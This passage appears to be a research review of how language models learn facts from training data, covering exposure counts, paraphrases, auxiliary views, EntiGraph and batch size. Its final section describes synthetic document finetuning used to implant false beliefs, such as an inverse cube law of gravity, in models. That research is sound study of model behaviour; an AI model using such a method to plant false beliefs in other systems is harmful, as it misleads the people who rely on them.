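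So a model may be able to use a concept that appears in only one training text. If the corpus discusses thousands of similar concepts in varied ways, the model may learn a way of storing them that also works for that one. This weakens the claim that every concept needs varied contexts of its own, and it may help explain why large models can answer questions about things few people have written about.

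These experiments don't test whether independent sources matter, because every biography of a person came from one profile. They also test only questions with short answers. Using two-step questions, Zhang and colleagues showed that a model may be able to extract a fact and still struggle to use it in an inference.

### Varying contexts at equal exposure

It is hard to say exactly what differs between two contexts written in real sentences, so *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses artificial sequences of tokens instead of English. Each fact is a pair of tokens, comparable to "France" and "Paris", placed in a sequence of 50 tokens. The other 48 come from a vocabulary of three, and a table of probabilities determines which token tends to follow which. A template consists of one such table and two positions for the fact.

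The researchers trained small four-layer models on 100 facts, with each fact appearing in one to nine of 10 templates and roughly the same total number of appearances. To test a fact, they put its first token in a template where it had never appeared in training, gave the model the first half of the sequence, and checked whether the continuation included the right second token.

The benefit of variety depended on how the templates differed:

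| What differed between templates | One or two templates per fact | Nine templates per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the fact | Severe failure in new templates | Slightly slower learning |
| Pattern of the other tokens | Slightly slower learning | Slower learning |
| Both | Failure in new templates | Slower learning |

When the fact always appeared in the same two positions, the models needed very little variety in training templates to recall it in new ones, because its location was enough of a clue. When the position changed, a model trained on each fact in only one or two templates generally failed to recall it in new ones, even with more training. Its recall in familiar templates was nearly perfect throughout, so a test using the original contexts would have missed the problem.

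Models also took longer to learn a fact that appeared in more templates, even when tested in those same templates. After about 3,000 training steps, they did best in new templates on facts they had seen in an intermediate number of templates. By 4,000 steps they were improving on the facts with many templates, and by 16,000 they had made up for the slow start. In the plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 version of *Facts in Stats*, the team writes that greater variety helps in the long run but means models need more training to learn reliably.

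This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found that models learn words with varied neighbours later. Variety slows learning at first and helps mainly when the model has to use what it has learned in a new setting. A measure of how early a model predicts a word would detect the slowdown more readily than the benefit.

Behnia and colleagues also clarify the argument about shared encodings by pointing out that a model which recalls the facts in every template would fit the training data perfectly at every level of variety. The low-variety models had enough capacity for this solution, but training led them to one that worked only in familiar templates. The team traced these failures to particular components by transplanting parts of a successful model into others. Variety therefore matters because it affects which solution training finds among several that fit the data equally well.

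Their templates are very different from genres or authors, but the results suggest that a modest amount of variety provides much of the benefit. The severe failures occurred with one or two templates out of ten, and going up to nine mostly slowed the models down.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Neither set of experiments makes frequency unimportant, since both gave the models hundreds of exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how the number of exposures affects the amount a model can store. They counted knowledge in bits. The six attributes and the pronoun in one of their biographies allow so many combinations that picking out the right one takes

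$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. The researchers trained models with up to half a billion weights on the profiles of 10,000 to 10 million people. They then used each model's loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many bits it had stored.

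Models could store about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million weights therefore has room for roughly four million of these people at 1,000 exposures each, or roughly two million at 100. Ten times the exposure doubles the capacity, so the returns diminish. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reviews later work that puts the limit higher, at about 3.6 bits, and gives an overall range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

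An exposure here means one encounter with a fact, in any wording. The main dataset gave each person a newly generated biography every time, so the model almost never saw the same text twice. The researchers also trained other models on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. Capacity was only slightly lower, which they attribute to the models using some of it to store the exact sentences. Their earlier work had found that almost none of the knowledge learned from such fixed biographies can be extracted. Varying the text therefore makes much more of the knowledge usable, even though the amount stored is nearly the same.

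They also trained models on 40 Llama 2 rewrites of each person's biography, using each rewrite 25 times. The rewrites added irrelevant and sometimes invented details, but capacity stayed close to 2 bits, as one would expect if the model mostly stores each fact once instead of storing all 40 versions.

### Competition from other text

Whether a model learns a fact also depends on what else is in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to learn. Compared with training on the useful biographies alone at 100 exposures per fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

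When the other seven eighths of the data repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, the model's capacity for the useful facts did not fall. The gradient calculation suggests that this is because a model soon memorises those biographies, which then produce almost no error. Similarly, 10,000 copies of a legal notice might waste computing time without crowding out much other knowledge.

Marking the useful biographies with a special token at the start cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The model learned to prioritise text with this token without being given its meaning. The researchers liken this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia article. An exposure can therefore have more effect when the model can identify its source as informative. Neither a count of mentions nor a count of contexts would measure this difference.

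### When rare facts are hardly learned at all

Below a certain frequency, a model may learn almost nothing about a set of facts, however varied the texts are. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and changed the biographies' share of the training tokens. Each time a biography appeared, a program shuffled its sentences and chose one of five templates for each, so the wording varied. To test a fact, the researchers had the model complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

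A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, got almost none of the facts right when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training data. Its accuracy started to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Similar jumps appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

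These shares are much larger than any single subject has in a real corpus, but each biography was still rare. For the smaller model, 30% means that each biography appeared once in about 110 million tokens. The larger model crossed its threshold between one appearance per 430 million tokens and one per 320 million. In both cases, the larger model could learn facts that appeared less often.

Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, the team extended the training of the smaller model sixteenfold and of the larger one fourfold. Each biography then appeared hundreds or thousands of times, but accuracy stayed near zero. The number of steps the 70-million-weight model needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the biographies became rarer. The raw count was already well above the 100 exposures that had worked for Allen-Zhu and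 Li when there was nothing else to learn, so frequency relative to other text mattered more than the raw count.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone filling a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Learning more from general web text also lowers the loss, but by less as the model grows, because a bigger model has already captured the most useful patterns. A fact becomes worth storing once it appears often enough to lower the loss more than web text would with the same capacity. Their theory predicts that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size, and they found such a relation for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia.

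The same threshold appeared when models learned a skill instead of names and dates. The team replaced the pages about slopes in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, using new numbers each time. Models gave almost no correct answers when they were small or when mathematics text made up a small share of their training data. Accuracy rose abruptly once the model or the share was large enough.

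This is the best evidence in these experiments for the exposure view. The biographies had plenty of variety, but it did not help below the threshold. A threshold could be consistent with the smooth curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to Wikipedia facts. Those facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so if each had its own threshold, their average could still rise smoothly.

One of the team's remedies was to remove some of the biographies so that the model trained on the rest more often, which increased the total number it memorised. The other was to add short restatements of the facts, which fit more mentions into the same number of tokens. Paraphrasing can therefore help just by raising the mention count, so an experimenter who adds paraphrases without removing anything can't attribute the gain to variety.

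### Repeating part of a corpus

Developers who run short of good text often repeat whole collections, such as a set of mathematics pages. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported that this can be harmful. According to a summary of their experiment in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 10% of the training tokens came from a subset that the model read repeatedly, and the other 90% were new. Performance suffered most at intermediate levels of repetition. The capacity results suggest a possible reason. With the share fixed at 10%, more repetition means a smaller subset. A tiny subset takes little capacity to memorise, and a large one hardly repeats. A subset in between may be both large enough to use up capacity and repeated often enough for the model to memorise it.

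Later work was more encouraging. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training for up to about four passes over a dataset could work nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. Li and colleagues then tested whether this holds for every kind of text. They trained models on web pages mixed with one of four collections (mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text), kept the total amount of training fixed for each model size, and measured the loss on held-out pages from that collection.

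For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text were nearly as good as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes over half of the text were slightly worse than one pass over all of it, and results became much worse beyond two passes. New text gave a lower loss than repeated text in both cases. Results for code and medical text also got worse, to varying degrees, when repeats replaced new pages.

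A developer who has used all the good text available must either repeat it or add ordinary web pages. When these options were compared, the best number of passes through the good text was about five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. These numbers rose slightly with model size when bigger models also got proportionally more training data. They hardly depended on the amount of unique text in the collection, but they did depend on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The best number of passes was lower when the learning rate started to fall earlier in training, perhaps because small steps late in training let models fit the details of particular pages.

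Li and colleagues explain the limit as a trade-off in which each pass teaches the model more about a collection's general patterns but also more about the quirks of its particular pages. Collections that models predict well, such as mathematics, seem to have fewer quirks and so allow more repetition. Across all their settings, the correlation between the lowest loss a model reached and the best number of passes was −0.94. Replacing new mathematics pages with repeats had little effect on the loss on scientific papers or news, so at these levels of repetition the harm was mostly limited to the repeated collection.

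The Wikipedia result does not show that repetition is bad for learning the facts on the repeated pages, because the test used other pages. A new Wikipedia article usually covers a different subject from those already in the training data, so repetition may have done worse largely because the model saw fewer subjects, rather than fewer accounts of the same one. A model trained on an article four times may well recall its contents better than a model trained on it once, even while it does worse on the rest of the encyclopedia.

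## Adding new knowledge to existing models

Most of the small models trained on invented biographies had no other training data, whereas a large model learning a new concept has already learned a lot about that concept's field. Researchers study the second case through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new documents, still by next-token prediction.

### Equal budgets for copies and retellings

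Lee and colleagues come closest to an experiment that separates the effect of the number of mentions from that of the variety of contexts. They collected 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. All appeared after OLMo 2's training data cutoff. To make sure the model hadn't been trained on them, they searched its corpus for each title and for ten random sentences from each document, and found no matches.

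GPT-4.1 then paraphrased every document paragraph by paragraph, keeping section headings and technical terms. GPT-5-mini wrote the auxiliary views, which were textbook chapters, blog posts, and Stack Exchange-style questions and answers.

The team trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights under four conditions. The first used only copies of the original documents, and the second cycled through each original and nine paraphrases of it. The third combined originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views, and the fourth used only auxiliary views. Each time, the team injected the text into 100 consecutive training steps and filled the rest of each batch with ordinary web text.

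Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. For the 7B model this was 41 million, equivalent to 195 copies of each document. In the combined condition, auxiliary views made up about 44% of those tokens, so that model trained on the originals and paraphrases much less often.

Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge. A factual item is a sentence from a document, rewritten to stand alone and end in a short phrase from the original. An inference item requires combining facts that the document doesn't put together. For example, one inference item for the paper on Direct Preference Optimization is about which expensive quantity no longer has to be estimated. The answer is the partition function, which can be worked out by combining a sentence about its cost with a passage showing that it cancels.

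There were 6,435 factual items and 430 inference items. The team measured the log-probability of each final phrase, which is higher when the model is more likely to produce the phrase. They also turned 4,515 of the factual items and 322 of the inference items into multiple-choice questions.

### Results from resumed pretraining

The most realistic version of the experiment picked up OLMo 2 7B's own pretraining from a copy saved at step 925,000. Lee and colleagues restored the original data stream, the learning-rate schedule and the internal state of the training program, and used batches of 1,024 sequences. These were the results after 100 steps:

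| Text about the documents | Factual accuracy | Inference accuracy | Factual log-probability | Inference log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 | −14.79 |
| Copies | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 | −12.85 |
| Nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 | −12.53 |
| Paraphrases and auxiliary views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 | −10.82 |
| Auxiliary views alone | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 | −10.62 |

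Copies raised factual accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and auxiliary views alone raised it by 8.0. The difference was larger for inference, where copies added 0.8 points and auxiliary views alone added 9.6. Paraphrases did no better than copies, and on inference they scored 0.4 points lower, about one question out of 322.

With the amount of text held fixed, new wording made almost no difference, but new framing improved results substantially. This is the clearest evidence so far that a concept's influence depends on more than the number of tokens about it. The gains are modest in absolute terms, though, since the best model still got more than half of the factual questions wrong. The run also covers only 100 steps late in training, and a model might respond differently to text included from the start.

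### Fewer mentions of the answer

The auxiliary views contained the factual answers less often than the originals did. Lee and colleagues counted how often each item's final phrase occurred in the three kinds of text:

| Text | Factual phrases per 1,000 tokens | Share of factual phrases present | Inference phrases per 1,000 tokens | Share of inference phrases present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.391 | 70% | 1.225 | 51% |
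| Paraphrases | 0.222 | 60% | 1.111 | 56% |
| Auxiliary views | 0.112 | 33% | 1.070 | 51% |

The model trained on views alone answered more factual questions correctly than the model trained on copies, even though it had trained on the factual phrases less than a third as often and two thirds of them never appeared in its text. Recall therefore did not depend only on how often a model had trained on the answer. The counts also make leakage an unlikely explanation for the result. Related models from OpenAI wrote the views and the questions, so they could have favoured the same phrases in both, but those phrases would then have appeared more often in the views.

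However, a phrase count can miss mentions, because a blog post can state a fact without using the document's words for it. The fact itself may have come up nearly as often in the views as in the originals. The result therefore rules out exact wording as the cause of the gain, but how often the fact was mentioned could still have contributed.

The evidence is weaker for inference, where the phrases were about equally common in all three kinds of text. An auxiliary view may also spell out a conclusion that the original leaves to the reader, which would turn an inference question into a recall question. For example, the forum answer on why the partition function cancels contains most of the answer to the sample inference item. Real commentary also spells out conclusions, so this is one way discussion can make a concept more useful to a model. But the 9.6-point gain may therefore not come from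 better reasoning about the same information.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Auxiliary views alone were worse than copies for learning the exact wording of the documents. Their factual log-probability was −11.99, against −10.00 for copies, so the model typically gave the original phrase about a seventh of the probability it had after training on copies. Someone who wants a model to reproduce a particular sentence would do better with copies than with retellings. The 32B model also learned wording faster from copies early in training, but by the end the combination of paraphrases and views worked better even on this measure.

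Larger models benefited more from auxiliary views. The 1B model gained little from them, an advantage appeared at 7B, and it kept growing through 32B. Lee and colleagues think they may have underestimated this trend, because they trained every size with the same learning rate and views helped more at higher rates. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's model had only 124 million weights and still benefited when they shuffled its biographies. Small models may therefore have trouble specifically with connecting different explanations of complicated material. If so, experiments on small models could understate how much varied discussion helps the large models that people use.

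The result mostly held in five models from other families with 7 to 12 billion weights. At an equal budget, adding views to paraphrases raised factual accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points and inference accuracy by 0.3 to 5.9 points. One of the five, OLMo 3 7B, assigned slightly lower probability to the factual phrases. Adding views also worsened factual results on the medical documents.

The equal budget could have put copies at a disadvantage, because the team repeated them more often to match the length of the views. To check, they ran the 7B model with half of this extra repetition and then with none. Views alone still gave the best accuracy, and copies never did better with less repetition. But in these runs, adding views to paraphrases improved factual accuracy by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Most of the remaining benefit came from replacing the originals and paraphrases with views alone.

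### Many genres from one source

A program that had been given the document wrote nearly all the auxiliary views, so the experiment tests the effect of reframing but not of independent authorship. It also shows that a mixture of genres isn't essential. At equal budgets, the 7B model's factual accuracy was 39.4% with textbook chapters alone, 39.8% with forum answers, 38.8% with blog posts and 39.8% with all three, though mixing them did improve log-probabilities. All three genres explain the material rather than just restate it, and this seems to matter more than the number of genres.

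The quality of the model writing the views mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues generated views with eleven configurations of various models, and the resulting factual accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. Accuracy was unrelated to the writing model's size or knowledge of the field, and the best views came from gpt-oss-20B, which knew the least about the subjects. This makes it unlikely that the benefit comes from a stronger model's expertise passing into a weaker one. Accuracy did rise with the amount of text a configuration produced (a correlation of 0.68). Because the total budget was fixed, longer sets of views were repeated fewer times. This fits the idea that distinct text is worth more than repeated text, though the evidence is a correlation across only eleven cases.

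Lee and colleagues gathered explanations that people had published on the web for two documents. As model size increased, these explanations gave larger gains in log-probability than paraphrases did, which matches the results for machine-written views. They call this result suggestive because it covers only two documents. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of independent authorship, because human explanations differ from paraphrases in genre and content too.

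Another of their experiments did use text by other authors, but about neighbouring subjects. They replaced some of the paraphrases with the papers and court opinions that the documents cite, or with machine-written textbook chapters on the background a reader would need. The table gives the largest rise in log-probability at equal budgets, leaving out the medical cases, which have no comparable citations:

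| Text | Factual gain | Inference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 7.35 | 3.95 |
| With background chapters | 6.68 | 3.97 |
| With cited works | 6.87 | 3.88 |

Neither replacement did consistently better than more paraphrases. Independent authorship is thus no advantage when the independent text is mostly about something else.

### What happens at each exposure

The weak results for paraphrases are puzzling, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording made invented biographies much easier to extract. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), a study of individual exposures, offers some help. The team, which is unconnected with Chang, Tu and Bergen's study of word learning, had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, the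 predecessor of OLMo 2, from copies saved early, midway and late in training, and added the passages to its batches.

Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, with 100 training steps between appearances. Another forty appeared ten times, but in new wording each time, and the last forty appeared once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps. The team tracked the log-probability of the final words in sentences from the passages, in paraphrases of those sentences, and in new statements that combined several facts.

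Each exposure produced a sudden rise in log-probability, followed by a decline as the model trained on other text. To measure the decline, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the total gain remained $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log-probability before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ is its value at the last peak, and $\ell(t)$ is its value $t$ steps after that peak. The share fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in $t$. This amount was 0.25 for exact sentences that the midway model had trained on as copies, so the model lost a quarter of the gain between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000.

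A model therefore learns a fact by accumulating small gains, which requires each new exposure to come before the last gain has disappeared. By extrapolating the forgetting trend for the same sentences, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would reach zero after about 100 billion tokens. In a training run of 6 trillion tokens, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced mentions for its gains to accumulate. The estimate is very rough because they observed only about 6 billion tokens of forgetting, and they expect the real threshold to vary between facts. Like Gu and colleagues' results, it suggests that a fact can be too rare to learn however long training lasts.

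At first, copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at each exposure on all three tests, including the one with reworded sentences. After the first exposure, each further copy added about the same gain, so ten well-spaced copies were too few to reach the diminishing returns that set in once a model has memorised a text. But the gains from copies usually faded faster, and by the end copies and paraphrases were about level.

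Forgetting differed little between copies and paraphrases. On reworded sentences, the midway model lost 0.25 of its gain per tenfold increase in steps after training on copies and 0.23 after training on paraphrases. The late model forgot statements combining several facts faster after paraphrases than after copies. Each condition used different passages, so some facts may have been easier to retain. The team measured only probabilities and did not check whether the model could produce the answers.

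### Why studies disagree about paraphrases

Lee and colleagues trace the conflict to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences with 512 tokens each, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 85 times as much text per step. A repeated document makes up more of a small batch, which leaves less ordinary text to keep the model from fitting the document's exact wording.

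To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues trained models on six documents with different batch sizes. In the 7B model at a batch size of 64, copies improved inference for about 20 exposures, then performance dropped sharply. With nine paraphrases, inference kept improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, copies were almost as good as paraphrases for inference. Paraphrases helped factual learning at small batch sizes but did slightly worse than copies at 256. In the resumed pretraining run, which used a batch size of 1,024, neither was consistently better.

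On this account, paraphrases help by preventing overfitting, which large batches prevent even without paraphrases. Auxiliary views kept their advantage at a batch size of 1,024, so they must also help in some other way. Developers train large models with batches of millions of tokens, so lightly rewording a text may add little there unless the text recurs very often.

Batch size is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the disagreement between the two older studies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch for hundreds of exposures, while Chang and colleagues stopped at ten, well before copies started to do harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The disagreement is also milder than Lee and colleagues suggest. They write that paraphrasing degraded factual learning in Chang and colleagues' study, but copies and paraphrases finished roughly equal there.

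Chang and colleagues also ran their experiment with a batch size of 128, where paraphrases should have shown a clearer benefit. Forgetting was mostly faster than with large batches, and paraphrases did not slow it. When tested on exact sentences, the midway model lost 0.31 of its gain per tenfold increase in steps, whether it had trained on repeated text or paraphrases. The number of exposures and the spacing between them probably matter along with batch size.

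### Learning facts one after another

Developers sometimes need to add facts to a finished model one at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with open Qwen3 models. They invented facts that mostly contradict common knowledge, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

One method repeated a statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The team then asked new questions of five types:

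| Question type | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behaviour? |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? |
| Application | How should someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? |
| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? |

Models trained on repeated statements did well on recall and paraphrase questions but worse than the other models on the remaining three types. They often recited the fact without answering the question. To measure this, O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer both strictly and leniently, with the lenient grade giving credit for any answer that contained the fact. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones for models trained on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher for those trained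 on varied examples.

Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently improve the three harder types. In a further test, the team used 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it, without worked applications. The difference between lenient and strict scores fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. This is evidence that variety can make a fact more usable even when the training text doesn't spell out the conclusions, and it addresses the main doubt about Lee and colleagues' inference results.

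The team then taught a 4B model twenty facts in sequence and tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact was taught with repeated statements, compared with 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

It would be natural to conclude that the varied examples had given each fact a firmer hold, but another experiment contradicts this. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and chose the method separately for the first fact and for the later ones. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that it still answered correctly:

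| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained a fact after later training depended on how it learned the later facts, not on whether it had seen varied examples of the original one.

Repeatedly training a model on one sentence seems to make it answer almost any question with the newest fact. In 54 cases from the twenty-fact sequence with repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about an earlier fact. About 69% of its wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. Yet the statement of the forgotten fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained, so training had not completely erased it.

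These results may not carry over to pretraining. The team trained on one example at a time, which is where Lee and colleagues would expect copies to do the most harm. Repeating a sentence also changed the weights more than varied examples did, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The model also lost general ability. Even with varied examples, its average score on unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty facts.

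### Fact sheets and full documents

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a clear list of facts is not the best way to teach a model those facts. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and wrote a structured sheet for each, listing its people, places and other details. From each sheet, they generated news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional text and 95% ordinary web text, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the events.

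Llama 3.1 8B improved most when it trained on documents in several styles and least when it trained on the sheets, even though it had memorised most of the sheets almost perfectly. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that no single genre is essential.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. There were far fewer sheets than documents, and fictional text always made up the same share of a batch, so the model saw each sheet many more times than each document. Sheets and documents also differ in format, and the questions came from the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also left some events out of training, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training text. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o's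 fictional events are generally like. Experiments with invented facts need this kind of control, because otherwise researchers can mistake better guessing for knowledge of the facts.

### Expanding a small library

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They expected that rewording the texts would not be enough. They argue that models learn linear algebra easily because lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code analyse and apply the ideas in a textbook as well as restating them.

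In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the important people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how each pair and each group of three are related there. A list of 30 items gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short article can produce many different texts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the method and likewise attributes the diversity of the texts to the graph of items.

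The team used GPT-4 and EntiGraph to expand the library to 455 million tokens, about 350 times its original size. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles and books, without letting it consult them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone made the model worse. Ordinary rephrasing improved accuracy, but by less per added token than EntiGraph, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens of rephrased text because the gap was already clear.

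GPT-4 might have added knowledge of its own, but that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the same questions correctly without the texts. For comparison, Llama 3 reached 60.4% when a search tool supplied relevant passages with each question.

The form of the training text also affected what the models wrote. Yang and colleagues asked the models for summaries from memory, then counted the false claims and the claims that captured an important point. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts added false claims and hardly any important ones, while the EntiGraph model added important claims and only slightly more false ones.

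With EntiGraph, accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of tokens, up to 455 million. This somewhat supports the exposure view, since the model needed an enormous amount of text to learn a small library. But every added token also came from a new text, so quantity and variety increased together. The comparison with rephrasing suggests that the extra text has to be varied in content.

Yang and colleagues explain with a simple model why rearranging old information should help at all. Suppose that a document links A to B in one passage and B to C in another. They assume that training stores only the links a text states, so a model trained on the document never learns that A is connected with C. A generated text about A and C traces the chain and states the missing link outright. After $t$ such texts, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

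$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the document links directly, and $C$ depends on how many pairs a chain of links connects. The missing pairs fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the proportion in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that the next text supplies a particular link in that group. The curve rises quickly at first, slows as the easy links run out, then levels off. It fits the measured accuracy closely. However, a formula with this many adjustable terms could fit many curves, and real models do generalise beyond the links they have trained on.

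The original document determines the ceiling in the formula. More retellings bring the model closer to everything that follows from that document, but they can't add a link that doesn't follow from it. A second author who has run a different experiment or found a counterexample can add such a link and so raise the ceiling.

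## Implanted beliefs: number, variety and agreement of documents

Most of the facts in these experiments concerned people, events or papers that were new to the models, so the models could learn them without rejecting anything they had already learned. Many influential ideas, however, conflict with earlier ones. A new theory usually contradicts an older one, and a model may describe the new theory accurately while still treating it as false. Researchers implant false claims to study what makes a model rely on a claim. If the model then uses a claim that contradicts its earlier training, the new documents must be responsible.

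### Documents from a world where the claim is true

The main method for implanting beliefs is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450 °F (232 °C). It is usually 350 °F (177 °C).

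The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages for training.

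These documents supply a great many mentions and auxiliary views, but no independent contexts, because all of them derive from one description.

### Belief depth

Researchers who write that a model "believes" a claim usually mean only that it behaves as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge. They divide belief depth into generality, robustness and internal representation.

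Generality is whether the model applies the claim in tasks that never mention it. For the cake claim, the team had models write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged. In one test, the prompt warned the model that recent finetuning had taught it something false and told it to answer from first principles. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

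Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim look like its activations for true statements.

The 24 claims fell into four groups, according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
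| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

For comparison, the team also tried putting the claim in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and editing the weights that link a subject to an attribute. Weight editing mostly failed to change how models reasoned about related topics. Prompting and document finetuning both changed it, but when challenged, prompted models tended to drop the claim, while finetuned models kept defending all but the most implausible claims.

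Some egregious claims shaped a model's answers in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning rarely changed a model's answer. Qwen3-32B, which reasons step by step before it answers, changed position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one test, its reasoning mentioned that 350 °F is common advice, but its final answer was 450 °F.

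Evidence in the prompt had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, finetuned models stopped asserting the claim much more often. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as strongly, so this mostly shows that documents in the prompt can override what training documents lead a model to assert by default.

### Variety with the number of documents fixed

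Slocum and colleagues also tested which properties of the documents mattered. In the experiment most relevant to this report, they kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the original description.

Using more prompts hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved their use of the claim in related reasoning. A researcher who asked only direct questions, such as what temperature to bake a cake at, would have concluded that variety doesn't matter.

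This agrees with the smaller-scale finding by O'Neill and colleagues that repeating a statement was enough for recall but not for application. However, as with Lee and colleagues' auxiliary views, some of the more varied documents may explicitly state the consequences being tested, such as safety in bakeries, so part of the improvement could be recall.

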